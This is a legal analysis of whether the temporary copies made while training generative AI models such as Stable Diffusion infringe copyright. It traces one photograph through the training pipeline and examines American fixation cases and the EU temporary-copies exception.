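# Transient and Incidental Copies in AI Training: Whether Copies Made and Then Deleted Infringe Copyright

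## The copies made in training and the argument that they are lawful

To train a generative AI model, a computer processes a very large collection of works, such as photographs, articles or songs, and adjusts the model slightly after each group of examples. The computer can process only data it holds, so the developer has to copy every work, usually several times. A training copy is any copy made while preparing or running the training, from the first download to the data in a processor's memory. Most of these copies never reach a reader or viewer, and some last a few seconds.

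Developers and their supporters argue that these copies are by-products of a technical process and that the developer deletes them afterwards, so they infringe copyright no more than the copy a web browser makes when someone looks at a picture online. Copyright owners answer that even a short-lived copy counts as a copy, and that each one needs permission or its own legal defence.

### The law in outline

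The reproduction right is the copyright owner's exclusive right to copy a work or authorise others to copy it. In the European Union, it comes from Article 2 of the InfoSoc Directive, a 2001 law on copyright in digital media. Article 2 covers "temporary or permanent reproduction by any means and in any form" of all or part of a work, as quoted in the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) to the EU's highest court.

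An exception permits, on stated conditions, copying that the reproduction right would otherwise forbid. The temporary-copies exception, Article 5(1) of the same directive, exempts certain copies that are transient or incidental. The text and data mining exception, in Articles 3 and 4 of a 2019 directive, permits copying for automated analysis that generates information such as patterns and trends. Article 3 covers copying by research organisations, while Article 4 covers copying by anyone with lawful access to a work whose owner has not opted out.

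Under fair use, an American defence, a court weighs four factors rather than applying a checklist. The factors are the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the harm to the work's market. The court then decides whether the unlicensed copying was fair on balance.

### One photograph, from link to weights

Stable Diffusion, an image generator, is a well-documented example because its developers published many of the details and Stability AI, the English company behind it, has had to describe the process in court. Stability AI released it in August 2022 with CompVis, an academic research group in Munich.

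Suppose a photographer posts a picture of a lighthouse on her website, with a short description in the page's code for people who cannot see it. The picture's route into training starts with a list such as LAION-5B, which holds 5.85 billion pairs of image links and captions compiled by the German non-profit LAION. The paper *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team extracted image links that came with descriptions from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Roughly 300 small cloud machines then downloaded the pictures, 10,000 links at a time. The team dropped image files under 5 kilobytes and captions under five characters, and ran the rest through CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption fits a picture. They kept English pairs that scored at least 0.28. About 90% of some 50 billion images failed the test. LAION would therefore have copied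 the lighthouse picture before knowing whether it was useful, and most of the copies it made at this stage never led to a training example.

After this stage, only a line of data remains for each picture. It contains an identifier, the picture's web address, the caption, the height and width, the CLIP score, and estimates of whether the picture is unsafe or carries a watermark, but not the picture itself. LAION describes its datasets as "simply indexes to the internet" in *Questions, answered*, a page for the public, and adds that "we subsequently discarded all the photos".

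Developers can't train on links, so the developer has to fetch the lighthouse picture again from the photographer's site, a step engineers call materialisation. LAION's tool for this, img2dataset, downloads, resizes and stores the pictures, and Schuhmann and colleagues estimate that ten machines could fetch the whole collection in a week. The developer also filters the pictures. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the first version trained on the English part of LAION-5B and then on 170 million high-resolution pictures. Later versions used a subset that left out pictures that were small, had a low score for visual appeal, or probably carried a watermark.

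In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a claim brought by the photo agency Getty Images in the English High Court, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith (2025) recorded Stability's account of the next steps. Stability stored a copy of each image on Amazon S3, a cloud storage service. During training, machines retrieved the images and made temporary copies in the memory of the GPUs, the processors that do the computing. Many training systems also make an intermediate copy on fast disks close to the processors, so that the processors do not have to wait for remote storage, but Stability's account does not include this step.

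In GPU memory, the lighthouse joins a batch, the group of examples that the model processes together in one training step. CompVis used batches of 2,048 pictures. The model card lists 32 machines with eight GPUs each and two rounds per step, so each GPU processed four pictures at a time. The card also lists a total of 150,000 GPU-hours, or about 24 days of continuous running across 256 GPUs. After each step, the next batch replaced the previous one in memory. An average step took around a second and a half if the total covers all four published versions, or closer to five seconds if it covers only the first.

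Within those seconds, an encoder compresses the picture into a "latent", a grid of numbers that represents it. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, this reduces about 786,000 numbers to about 16,000. The program adds random noise to the latent, and the model predicts the noise. From the error, the program calculates a small change to the weights (the numbers that make up the model) that would have improved the prediction. It adds up these changes across the batch and adjusts the weights once. The lighthouse is one of 2,048 pictures in the batch, and the others may push the weights in different directions. The latent is arguably another copy of the photograph, since a decoder can turn it back into a picture with some loss of detail.

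The same photograph can go through this process more than once. The High Court of Justice's *Appendix A Glossary of Terms* (2025) defines an epoch as a complete pass through the training data, and each new pass makes a new copy in memory. The published step counts give a rough estimate of the number of passes, assuming the same batch size throughout. The high-resolution stage of the first version loaded about 397 million pictures from a set of 170 million, or 2.3 passes. The stage before it loaded about 485 million from a set of 2.3 billion, so it reached at most about a fifth of them. All the training leading to version 1.4 involved some 2.4 billion loadings. If Stability stored the full English set, as its account implies, then many photographs were stored but possibly never copied into GPU memory.

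| Copy of the photograph | Where it sits | How long it lasts | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's copy for scoring | LAION's cloud machines | No published figure; LAION did the filtering between September 2021 and January 2022 | LAION's decision to discard it |
| Original file, before resizing | The developer's downloading machines | Normally seconds | The download tool, once it has written the resized version |
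| Stored dataset | Cloud storage (Amazon S3 for Stable Diffusion) | Weeks at least; no published end date | Someone's decision to delete it |
| Working copy, in systems that use one | Fast disks near the processors | Up to the length of the run | A clean-up script or an engineer |
| Batch copy | GPU memory | Seconds, and again on each pass | The next batch, automatically |
| Latent | GPU memory | Seconds at most, within one step | The next batch, automatically |
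| Weights | The finished model | Indefinitely | Nothing, and whether they hold a copy at all is in dispute |

Lawyers use several overlapping terms for such copies. A transient copy lasts only as long as a technical process needs it, and the machine then erases it automatically. An incidental copy is a by-product of such a process and has no existence or purpose apart from it. An intermediate copy is one that somebody makes on the way to another result and does not deliver to anyone. The batch copy fits all three descriptions fairly well. The stored dataset is an intermediate copy, but it hardly seems transient, because it lasted roughly a million times longer than the batch copy and remains until a person decides to delete it. Smith's description of the process does not mention deleting the images on Amazon S3.

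Training a language model involves much the same stages. *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio, Frosio and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers gather texts, remove duplicates and damaged files, and split the rest into tokens, the words or parts of words that a model takes as input. Each token is stored as a number that stands for a known piece of text, so anyone with the list matching numbers to text can still read a tokenised article.

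### The argument in four premises

Few advocates set out the whole defence in order. Put together from what different people have said, it runs like this:

1. The copies made in training serve only analysis. A program measures the works to find patterns, and nobody reads, displays or sells the copies.
2. The developer discards the copies when the analysis is done.
3. The finished model keeps no copy of any work.
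4. Copies of that kind do not infringe, as viewing an image on the web shows.

If all four hold, training does not infringe the reproduction right.

Stability AI made the argument about analysis when it asked an American court to dismiss a lawsuit by artists. It argued that its models learn which lines, colours and shades go with which subjects, and that the purpose "is not to enable the models to reproduce copies of training images", as quoted in The Fashion Law's *Stability AI Seeks Dismissal in Copyright Lawsuit Over AI Generator*. The company added that anyone who wanted to copy pictures wholesale could find far easier ways to do it. This seems to describe the aim correctly, but a court would still have to decide how to treat the copies that the aim requires.

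LAION is the clearest source for the claim that the copies are gone. However, its statement covers only LAION's own downloads, and the next sentence adds that any researcher who wants to use the dataset must download the pictures again, which is awkward for developers. LAION's deletion therefore doesn't help Stability, whose copies are separate. The word "discarded" also blurs the difference between a GPU automatically overwriting a batch and an owner deleting a stored dataset. The owner has to choose to delete the dataset, even though it took time and money to assemble and would be useful for the next model.

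The usual evidence that the model keeps nothing is its size. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, divides four gigabytes of model by more than five billion images and gets less than one byte per image, when even a tiny image file takes up thousands of bytes. An expert witness in the Getty case made a similar comparison between 220 terabytes of downloaded pictures and a model file of 3.44 gigabytes. The EFF's image count is too high, because the first versions were trained on the English part of the list and subsets of it, about 2.3 billion pictures. The corrected figure is roughly one and a half bytes per picture, which hardly weakens the point. But an average cannot rule out that a model has memorised a few particular pictures, as the EFF acknowledges.

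The last premise is the legal one, and it appeals mostly because of the comparison with browsing. A browser has to copy a photograph into memory to show it, and it often keeps another copy in its cache, a store of recently used data that makes pages load faster. Hardly anyone thinks that a reader needs a licence for this. Techdirt's *AI And Copyright* (2025) applies the same reasoning to machines: "You shouldn't need a permission slip to read a webpage", with or without software to help. The comparison shows that some temporary copies are lawful, but it doesn't explain why. If the reason is that a person is looking at the page, or that the photographer invited visitors to look, it may not apply to a training run.

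### No copy, an exempt copy, or a fair copy

People who argue that training copies are lawful often conflate three legal claims. The first is that training makes no copy in the legal sense. The second is that it makes a copy, but a statutory exception covers it. The third is that no specific exception covers the copy, but it is still fair use. A developer needs to establish only one of these, but each requires different proof. If there is no copy, the owner has no claim under the reproduction right, however commercial the project is. To rely on an exception, the developer must satisfy every condition in the statute. Under fair use, the court can consider all the circumstances, including the market for the copyrighted work, so prompt deletion is one fact among many.

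Bonadio and colleagues, whose article Google funded, argue that training a language model is not reproduction as such, because it "encodes statistical patterns rather than fixing protected expression". This is a plausible account of what happens to the weights for most works, but an incomplete account of the whole process. Bonadio and colleagues grant that "temporary copies of the data necessarily exist within the technical pipeline". Their claim thus depends on defining "training" narrowly, to include the adjustment of the weights but not the downloading and storage that come first.

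A looser version of this argument appears in popular writing, such as giovanh's *Why training AI can't be IP theft* (2025), which argues that developers don't need to license a "right to train". Copyright statutes list no such right, but they do list a right to copy, which developers may infringe when they copy works for training.

In *Like Company*, a Hungarian publisher's suit over the Gemini chatbot that is now before the EU's highest court, Google pleads that there was no reproduction and that, if there was one, the text and data mining exception or the temporary-copies exception covers it. Bonadio and colleagues present the denial as applying to the chatbot's answers. Mondaq's *CJEU to rule on AI chatbots and copyright in landmark case* reports a broader claim, that Gemini stores no articles and merely tokenises its training data. At the hearing, according to Courthouse News, Google's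 lawyer Zoltán Szür told the judges that "through automated analysis of texts, the model learns linguistic patterns". Defendants ordinarily plead alternative arguments like these, and doing so is not a sign of inconsistency, but it does suggest that Google would rather not rely solely on the claim that no copy was made.

**An exempt copy.** This argument is mainly European, because Europe has exceptions written for brief copies and for automated analysis. After a photographer sued LAION in Germany, the copyright scholar Andres Guadamuz discussed the temporary-copies exception in *Photographer sues LAION for copyright infringement*, a post on his blog TechnoLlama. He thought it unclear whether LAION would meet all the conditions but saw "a pretty good chance", because "we're making transient copies of things all the time". He was discussing copies that LAION made to score pictures and then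 threw away, which are easier to defend than a developer's stored dataset. LAION itself relies on the text and data mining exception for research. Bonadio and colleagues, including Guadamuz, fall back on the general version of that exception if a court finds that training involves copies. A defendant who relies on it has little need to prove that the copies were brief, because lawful access and whether the owner opted out matter more.

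On 13 January 2023, the artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI and two other companies over AI image models. By 16 January, the launch date given in Product Hunt's *Stable Diffusion Frivolous* (2023), a group of technology enthusiasts had put up a website of that name with an annotated attack on the complaint. *AI and Artists' IP* (Williams, 2024) quotes this passage from the site: "If a work is transformative…then it's not a violation of copyright". In US fair use law, a transformative use is one with a new purpose or character. The passage overstates the law, because a transformative purpose weighs in the defendant's favour under one fair use factor but does not decide the case.

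The EFF made the same case with more care. It treats the download as a separate step that is "both an intermediate use and an analytical use", comparable to the copying behind a search engine. It reasons that a right to use a work lawfully is worth little unless it includes the steps needed for that use. If generating new, non-infringing pictures is lawful, then copying old ones to make them should generally be lawful too. This is probably the most attractive version of the argument, because the EFF openly admits the copies and does not rely on how quickly they are deleted. The argument does depend on the outputs being lawful, and on how a court views their effect on the market for the originals.

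Google makes the same argument in its American filings. In a March 2025 comment to the White House, reproduced in part in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Google stresses importance of fair use in comment to White House* (2025), it maintains that fair use and text and data mining exceptions allow training on public material "without significantly impacting rightsholders". According to RightsTech's *Google says AI training is fair use* (2026), the company asks in a 2026 policy paper that such training "remain protected" by fair use, and proposes handling copyright complaints by comparing outputs with existing works instead of examining how a developer trained the model. Under that proposal, the training copies would hardly matter, whether or not the developer deleted them.

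### The reply: each copy is a reproduction

The opposing position starts from the word "temporary" in Article 2. European legislators included short-lived copies in the reproduction right and then wrote an exception for some of them, which there would have been little need for if such copies fell outside the right. An act of copying is complete once the copy exists, and deleting the copy later may reduce the harm but does not undo the act. A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2025), a German forum on public law, answers "yes" to the question whether training a language model counts as reproduction, noting that the right also covers partial copies and that the EU court has held that as few as eleven words can be enough if they reflect originality. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) concludes more cautiously that training "may involve" acts of reproduction. Szpunar has now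 taken a similar position in his opinion for the EU court, writing in a heading that using protected works to train language models "involves acts of reproduction". He considers the question hypothetical in the case before him and reserves the right to refine his views on such points, and the court has yet to rule.

The artists' complaint in *Andersen v. Stability AI* (2023) rests on the same idea. It alleges that Stability "downloaded or otherwise acquired copies of billions of copyrighted images without permission". This claim concerns the first step and would stand even if Stability had deleted every file the next day. The complaint also calls image generators "21st-century collage tools", a much more doubtful claim about the model, and the Frivolous site and the EFF directed much of their criticism at it. In October 2023 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California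 (2023) found the complaint defective in numerous respects and dismissed most of it, with permission to amend. The claim of direct infringement survived, as the artists' lawyer Matthew Butterick soon pointed out.

The developers' own evidence supports the copyright owners' claim that copies were made. Both sides in the Getty case agreed that training Stable Diffusion involved reproducing works by storing them. The court did not decide whether that was lawful, because Getty had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom and abandoned that part of its claim.

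Even if every training copy is a reproduction, training may still be lawful, because a reproduction can be exempt or fair. Someone can therefore accept the reply in full and still side with the EFF. The reply directly contradicts only the claim that there is no copy. The disagreement over the other two claims is largely about whether to judge the copies together or separately. The EFF looks at the process as a whole and judges the early steps by the use they lead to. Owners want a court to take the copies one at a time, so that a developer who stores the lighthouse picture for a month has to justify that month, and cannot do it by pointing to the second and a half that the picture spent in a GPU.

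## When a copy is too brief to count in American law

In American law, a computer can hold a work briefly without making a "copy" of it. If a GPU holds a training batch that briefly, the photographer has no claim over the batch's copy of her lighthouse photograph.

The rule comes from two definitions in section 101 of the Copyright Act. A copy is a physical object that holds a work in fixed form, whatever the technique, and that lets someone perceive, reproduce or communicate the work, with or without a machine. A work is fixed when its embodiment in the object is "sufficiently permanent or stable" to let someone do those things "for a period of more than transitory duration". The federal government's official text on GovInfo also includes the words "by or under the authority of the author" in the definition of "fixed". Read literally, those words would mean that a work is never fixed in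 an unauthorized copy, but the judges in the cases below gave them no weight.

Fixation therefore requires an object to hold the work in a retrievable form (embodiment) and to keep holding it for long enough (duration). An example in the U.S. Copyright Office's *DMCA Section 104 Report* (2001) shows the difference. A mirror held in front of a book never embodies the page, no matter how long it stays there, but a memory chip embodies the page as soon as it stores it, leaving only duration in question. GPU memory consists of such chips, so the dispute about batch copies is almost entirely about duration.

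### Four views of duration

Peak Computer repaired machines made by MAI Systems. When a Peak technician switched on a customer's computer, the computer loaded MAI's operating system into random-access memory (RAM), which loses its contents when the power goes off. MAI's licences did not allow this. In *MAI v. Peak* (1993), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that loading the software made a copy. In the passage reproduced in Digital Law Online, a legal treatise, the judges reasoned that the software in memory was stable enough to count as a copy because Peak could read the system's error log and diagnose the fault. They quoted the words "transitory duration" without analysing them. The U.S. Copyright Office counted at least nine other courts that had followed the decision by 2001.

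Congress responded in 1998 with section 117(c), a narrow exemption for repairs. According to the Federal Circuit (2005), it applies only if the copy is made solely by switching on a machine that lawfully contains the program, the purpose is maintenance or repair, and the repairer uses the copy for nothing else and destroys it immediately afterwards. The exemption changed the result for repairers but left the rule in place. It also covers only computer programs, so it does not help someone who loads photographs. A broader bill, introduced in 1997, would have allowed temporary copies "incidental to the operation of a device" during an otherwise lawful use. Congress did not adopt this provision, which would be useful to AI developers today.

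In 2001, the U.S. Copyright Office delivered a study that Congress had requested. The Office argued that Congress had meant copyright owners to control every reproduction with economic value, and that this value lies in being able to copy, perceive or communicate the work. Under its test, a reproduction counts unless it appears "so fleetingly that it cannot be copied, perceived or communicated". The Office conceded that almost every reproduction in a working computer would count, since nobody would build a memory that stores data but can't return it. It saw no principled way to choose a time limit ("Hours? Minutes? Seconds? Nanoseconds?"), so it preferred this test.

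Critics of *MAI*, including the copyright scholars Pamela Samuelson and Jessica Litman, thought that Congress never intended RAM copies to count. A House of Representatives report on the 1976 Act supports them to some extent, because it lists works "captured momentarily in the 'memory' of a computer" among those that are not fixed. The Office replied that the important word is "momentarily", and that a program can stay in RAM for as long as the power is on. It also pointed to a 1980 exemption for copies that are an essential step in running a program, which Congress would hardly have needed if RAM copies did not count. This is a good argument that some RAM copies count, but it doesn't show that a copy lasting one second does.

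In the Fourth Circuit case *CoStar Group v. LoopNet, Inc.* (2004), LoopNet ran a website where subscribers, mostly estate agents, posted commercial property listings. Some of them uploaded photographs that belonged to its competitor CoStar. Each photograph went into the RAM of a LoopNet computer, where an employee glanced at it, and then onto the site. The court held, by two votes to one, that LoopNet had not itself copied anything. It called transitory duration "both a qualitative and quantitative characterization", meaning that a judge should consider whether the data is merely in transit as well as how long it stays. A company that passes on its users' data without regard to its content does not fix it, whereas someone who loads software for their own use does, because the software then serves the computer or its owner.

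Zimmerman (2005), in *CoStar Reopens Settled Fixation Issue in Online Digital Environment*, described the Fourth Circuit's fixation ruling in *CoStar v. LoopNet* as a "little-noticed" alternative holding that undermined an unbroken line of RAM cases. Stanford CIS (2008), a law school centre on technology, likewise saw an indirect disagreement with *MAI*, although the Fourth Circuit cited *MAI* for the point that loading software can infringe. The holding is odd because LoopNet hosted the photographs on a public website, presumably for much longer than any buffer holds data, so duration can't have mattered much to the outcome. The decision rested mainly on the ground that LoopNet's subscribers made the copies.

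In *Cartoon Network LP, LLLP v. CSC Holdings, Inc.* (2008), the Second Circuit did treat how long the data lasted as decisive. The cable company Cablevision wanted to let customers record programmes on hard disks at its own premises instead of in a box at home. Its system split off a second stream of every channel and ran it through two buffers, whether or not anyone had requested a recording. One buffer held at most 0.1 seconds of each channel and the other at most 1.2 seconds, and new data constantly overwrote the old. The trial judge found that the buffers made copies, because the system could reproduce programmes from them.

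The appeal judges reversed this ruling. They accepted that the buffers embodied the programmes, since every second of each programme passed through, but held that "a fleeting 1.2 seconds" was probably transitory. They read *MAI* as a case in which the software had stayed in memory for at least several minutes and nobody had argued about duration. They also rejected the Office's 2001 test, because the words "transitory duration" would have no function if a work counted as fixed whenever a machine could copy it from memory.

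| Authority | What decides whether a brief copy counts | A picture in GPU memory for about a second |
|---|---|---|
| Ninth Circuit, 1993 | Whether someone could make use of the work in memory | Probably a copy |
| U.S. Copyright Office, 2001 | Whether a person or machine could perceive, reproduce or communicate it | A copy, because the processor reads it |
| Fourth Circuit, 2004 | How long it stays, and whether it is only passing through | Probably a copy, because it serves the developer |
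| Second Circuit, 2008 | How long each piece of data stays | Probably not a copy |

The Second Circuit cited *CoStar* as support, and the two courts agree that duration matters, but their approaches favor opposite sides when applied to AI training. *CoStar* works against a developer because, unlike a telephone company that doesn't care what its customers say, a developer selects and filters the pictures, then feeds them to its own processors to build its own product. The Second Circuit's approach is therefore by far the best for developers, but courts elsewhere don't have to follow it. The artists sued Stability AI in California, where *MAI* is binding and a judge can reject the Second Circuit's reading of it.

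### What the Copyright Office said about training

In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), the U.S. Copyright Office wrote that developers building datasets download works, move them between storage systems, convert them to other formats and make filtered subsets, and that these steps "clearly implicate the right of reproduction". Most commenters agreed or did not dispute this. They included Samuelson, the critic of *MAI*, who wrote with Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag that web scraping before training creates "locally stored copies of millions or billions of copyrighted works". Some commenters pointed out that developers may discard the data after training. The Office answered that this "does not affect the infringement analysis", and added that major developers reportedly often keep their datasets for later projects.

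The Copyright Office was much less sure about batches. It found that works, or large parts of them, are "temporarily reproduced" as the model processes them, and that these copies "may persist long enough to infringe", depending on the model, the hardware and the software. In a footnote, it cited both *MAI* and *Cartoon Network* without choosing between them, and it did not return to its own 2001 test. The footnote also suggests that the question may matter little, given all the other copying involved.

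This is a careful reading of unsettled law, but its status is uncertain. The Office published it on 9 May 2025 as a "pre-publication" version. According to Manatt's *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Report on Copyrighted Works in Generative AI Training*, this was less than 24 hours before the dismissal of Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Office. HHR Art Law's *Sneak Peak* (2025) noted that there was still no final version that July. In any case, the Second Circuit's treatment of the 2001 report shows that courts follow the Office only as far as its reasoning persuades them.

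### The lighthouse and the 1.2-second buffer

Since the answer depends on hardware and software, it helps to work through a real system. CompVis trained the first version of Stable Diffusion for 237,000 steps on small pictures and 194,000 on larger ones. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1 Model Card* lists another 515,000 steps for version 1.2, and CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4* a further 225,000 for version 1.4. That makes 1,171,000 steps in all. Assuming that the published 150,000 GPU-hours cover exactly these steps:

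- 150,000 GPU-hours ÷ 256 GPUs = 586 hours, or about 2.11 million seconds
- 2.11 million seconds ÷ 1.171 million steps = 1.8 seconds per step
- 1.8 seconds ÷ 2 rounds per step = 0.9 seconds per round

The last division is needed because a GPU can discard the first round's pictures once it has calculated their effect on the weights. On this estimate, the lighthouse picture spends about 0.9 seconds in GPU memory each time it is used in training, slightly less than the longest time that data stayed in Cablevision's buffers.

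The estimate is rough. If the hours also cover version 1.3, a separate branch from version 1.2, the figure drops to just under 0.8 seconds. If they cover only the first version, it rises to about 2.4 seconds. Small pictures take less time than large ones, and some of the hours were probably lost to interruptions. The loading software also usually prepares the next pictures while the GPU is still working on the current ones. If the lighthouse picture stays in ordinary memory for one round before its turn, the machine holds it for 1.8 seconds instead of 0.9.

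Newer hardware is much faster. NVIDIA reports that 256 of its H100 GPUs process about 13,300 images per second when training a Stable Diffusion model. At that rate, a batch of 2,048 images takes about 0.15 seconds.

The Second Circuit did not make 1.2 seconds a legal limit. If it had, the same training run could infringe copyright on old machines but not on new ones. The figure was the longest that Cablevision's equipment held any data, and the judges stressed that the system automatically overwrote each piece as soon as it had processed it. This is also true of a batch. Nor did the judges dispute a 1994 Virginia decision which suggested that a program might not be fixed if someone shut the computer down "within seconds or fractions of a second" of loading it. A batch copy's duration is much closer to one second than to the several minutes that they assumed in *MAI*. A New York court would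 probably find that the copy is not fixed, whether it lasts 0.8 seconds or 2.4.

A copyright owner could still distinguish Cablevision, because its buffers never held more than 1.2 seconds of a programme at a time, whereas a GPU holds the whole lighthouse image at once, though at reduced size. A text training example can also hold a complete article, since those for Meta's Llama 3 ran from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Strictly, this should make no difference, because completeness concerns whether a work is embodied, and the Second Circuit had already found that the buffers embodied the works. But the judges called their inquiry "fact-specific" and warned that other factors could change the result.

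If the pictures in the dataset stayed on disk throughout the 586 hours, they stayed about 1.8 million times as long as any data in Cablevision's buffers, so there is no need to measure their duration precisely. The Act excludes only transitory storage, not all temporary storage. As the U.S. Copyright Office observed in 2001, section 112 contains an exemption for "ephemeral recordings", which broadcasters may keep for up to six months. Congress would not have needed to exempt these recordings if they were not copies.

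Cablevision also stored copies on its hard disks, and it avoided direct liability for them only because its customers had ordered the recordings. An AI developer can't use that defence, because it, not a customer, chooses which pictures to download for training.

### Whether repeated copies add up

A picture may go through the GPU several times, and copyright owners could argue that a court should count all the passes together. The trial judge in *Cartoon Network* reasoned similarly, finding that the "aggregate effect of the buffering" was to reproduce all of Cablevision's programming, which "can hardly be called de minimis" (too trivial to matter legally).

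He was answering a point about quantity, however, and the Second Circuit treated quantity and duration separately. It considered the successive seconds of a programme together when deciding whether the buffers embodied the work. For duration, it looked at how long each bit of data remained and did not add those periods together, even though Cablevision's buffers ran continuously. The court left open whether buffer copies, if they were copies, would be too trivial to matter.

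Adding up the time a picture spends in memory doesn't help owners much. Ten periods of 0.9 seconds total nine seconds, spread over weeks. Owners have a stronger argument that the developer can reload the picture whenever it likes, so its hold on the work is stable even though each period in memory is short. That is true, but only because the picture is stored in a file on disk, which is already a copy. The owner can sue over that file without adding up the time in memory.

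### Training without a stored dataset

The objection would matter more if a developer never wrote the pictures to disk. The developer would instead fetch each picture from the web when training needed it, pass it to the GPUs, and fetch it again for a second pass.

The U.S. Copyright Office stated in 2025 that the speed and scale of training require developers to download the dataset and copy it to fast storage first. One of its own sources, a comment by the law professor Daniel Gervais, says only that training from a local copy is more efficient. Gervais's claim seems closer to the truth for image models of Stable Diffusion's generation. The LAION team estimated that ten machines could download 5.85 billion pictures in a week, or nearly 1,000 per second each. At that rate, two machines could roughly have kept up with the run above, which used about 1,140 pictures per second. NVIDIA's faster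 system would need about fourteen. Dead links and slow websites would cause problems, but they don't look impossible to overcome.

Streaming would still leave some longer-lived copies. Developers shuffle the examples so that the model isn't trained on thousands of similar pictures in a row, and a streaming system can do this by drawing at random from a pool of pictures in memory. With a pool of 10,000 pictures and 1,140 leaving per second, the average picture waits about nine seconds, more than seven times the *Cablevision* figure. A system with a large enough pool would hold pictures for minutes, as in *MAI*. Somebody also has to select the pictures beforehand, and the software that scores them needs copies too.

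The closest technology the U.S. Copyright Office has considered is streamed audio, in a 2001 study of software that holds a few moments of sound in a buffer, plays them and discards them. The Office concluded that these buffers involve the reproduction right, and recommended that Congress protect them from liability when the stream itself is licensed. It opposed a general exception for temporary copies made during lawful uses. It also rejected the argument that a network makes no copy because it sends a work in small packets, since the packets passing through one machine may add up to most or all of the work. *Cartoon Network* considerably weakens the conclusion that buffers involve the reproduction right, but only where courts follow it. A developer that streamed its training data and kept its pools small would have a respectable argument in New York that it had made no copies before the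 weights, but would be taking a serious risk in California.

Stability says it stored each image on Amazon S3, so it did not train this way. In a pipeline like Stability's, a developer could argue that the batch in GPU memory, the latent, and perhaps the original file that the download tool holds for a few seconds before resizing it are too brief to count. That argument doesn't cover the stored dataset or a working copy that stays on fast disks during the run. Whether it covers LAION's copies for scoring depends on how long LAION kept them, which LAION has not published. The weights last indefinitely, so if they contain a copy of the lighthouse, the developer can't defend that copy as brief. A developer with a stored dataset therefore gains little by winning the argument about the GPU, because it still needs a licence, an exception or fair use for the files on its disks.

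## The European exception for temporary copies

Article 2 of the InfoSoc Directive, formally *Directive 2001/29/EC* (2001), covers temporary as well as permanent reproduction. EU law has no equivalent of the American fixation requirement, so a photographer who sues in the European Union doesn't have to show that a copy lasted for any length of time. According to recital 21, one of the numbered statements of purpose before the articles, legal certainty requires a definition this broad.

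European judges ask instead how much of the work exists at once. In *Football Association Premier League* (2011), the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, considered satellite decoders, which hold a fragment of a broadcast in memory and immediately overwrite it with the next one. It told national courts to ask whether the fragments that exist at a given moment, taken together, contain something of the author's own intellectual creation. If they do, the decoder has made a partial reproduction, however soon it erases them. The American judges in *Cartoon Network* took roughly the opposite approach. They added up the successive seconds of a programme, then found that the buffers did not infringe because they held each part so briefly.

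Stanford CIS doubted that anyone could prove technically what a decoder holds at a given moment. This probably matters less than it seems, because even Cablevision's 0.1-second buffer held about three frames of television, and a single frame can be creative enough to protect. If a machine holds a whole photograph, there is no question about whether it holds enough of the work.

Everything therefore depends on Article 5(1), the temporary-copies exception. It is the only exception in the Directive that every member state must adopt, and it lifts only the reproduction right, not the separate right to communicate a work to the public. In the European Court of Justice's *Infopaq International A/S v Danske Dagblades Forening* (2009), the judges divided it into five conditions, and a copy that fails any one of them loses the exemption:

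1. The copy is temporary.
2. It is transient or incidental.
3. It is an integral and essential part of a technological process.
4. Its sole purpose is either to let an intermediary pass a work between other people on a network, or to make a lawful use of the work possible.
5. It has no independent economic significance.

Recital 33 gives browsing and caching as examples of copying that the exception can cover, as long as they meet its conditions. The part about transmission applies to companies that carry other people's data and make copies along the way, for instance in routers. Under the same recital, these companies must not modify the information or interfere with accepted technology for measuring its use. Anyone who copies a work for their own purposes has to rely on the part about lawful use.

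In 2009 the court read the conditions strictly, because the exception departs from the general rule that the owner must authorise every reproduction. Two years later its Grand Chamber, the larger panel that hears important cases, repeated this but added that the exception must remain effective and leave room for new technologies. Sumption (2013), in *Public Relations Consultants Association Limited v The Newspaper Licensing Agency Limited*, a judgment for the UK Supreme Court, warned that the 2009 list of five conditions is only a paraphrase of the article. He called the conditions "overlapping and repetitive" and read them together. The paraphrase is wrong on one point, because it refers to the sole purpose of the process, whereas the Directive and the later rulings refer to the purpose of the copy, which may be much narrower.

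### Infopaq's four copies

Infopaq, a Danish company, sold summaries of newspaper articles on subjects its customers chose. To find the articles, employees cut the spines off newspapers and scanned each page to an image file. Software turned the image into text and deleted the image. It then searched the text for the customer's keywords, saved each match with the five words on either side, and deleted the text file. Finally, Infopaq printed a sheet with the extracts and their locations, such as page 3 of *Dagbladet Arbejderen*, 73% of the way into the text.

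In 2005 the association of Danish daily newspaper publishers learned of this and told Infopaq that it needed consent. Infopaq sued for a declaration that it didn't. Both sides accepted that an employee could read the newspapers, pick out articles and write summaries without anyone's permission. They disagreed only about the copies Infopaq made by having a machine do the searching.

The publishers counted four copies of each article or part of it. Whether the eleven-word extract was a reproduction depended on its content. The European Court of Justice held that single words are not protected, but that an author can show creativity in choosing and ordering them. It left the Danish courts to decide whether these extracts qualified, and noted that several keywords could produce several extracts from one article, which might add up to long passages. Adding extracts together is compatible with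 the later decoder ruling if they are stored at the same time, but it would be harder to justify if the software erased each one before saving the next.

On the second condition, the judges held that a copy is transient only if it lasts no longer than the technological process requires and the process deletes it automatically when it is no longer needed. They explained that if deletion depends on a person, especially the person using the works, there is "no guarantee" that it will happen, or happen on time.

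| Copy | What removes it | Transient? |
|---|---|---|
| Image of the page | The software, after converting it to text | Possibly, if deletion is automatic |
| Text of the page | The software, after the search | Possibly, if deletion is automatic |
| Computer file of the eleven-word extract | Unclear from the evidence | For the Danish courts to check |
| Printed extract | Someone who throws the paper away | No |

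Infopaq needed the copyright owners' consent for the whole process because it printed the extract. The printout was not transient, since paper lasts until somebody destroys it, and nobody had argued that it was incidental. The court therefore did not need to consider the other conditions.

The court's test has no fixed time limit. A slow process can justify a longer-lived copy than a fast one, so much depends on where the process ends. The judges tied each copy to its function, and a page image has no further function once it has been converted to text. Otherwise, Infopaq could have treated its whole monitoring business as "the process" and kept its page images for years.

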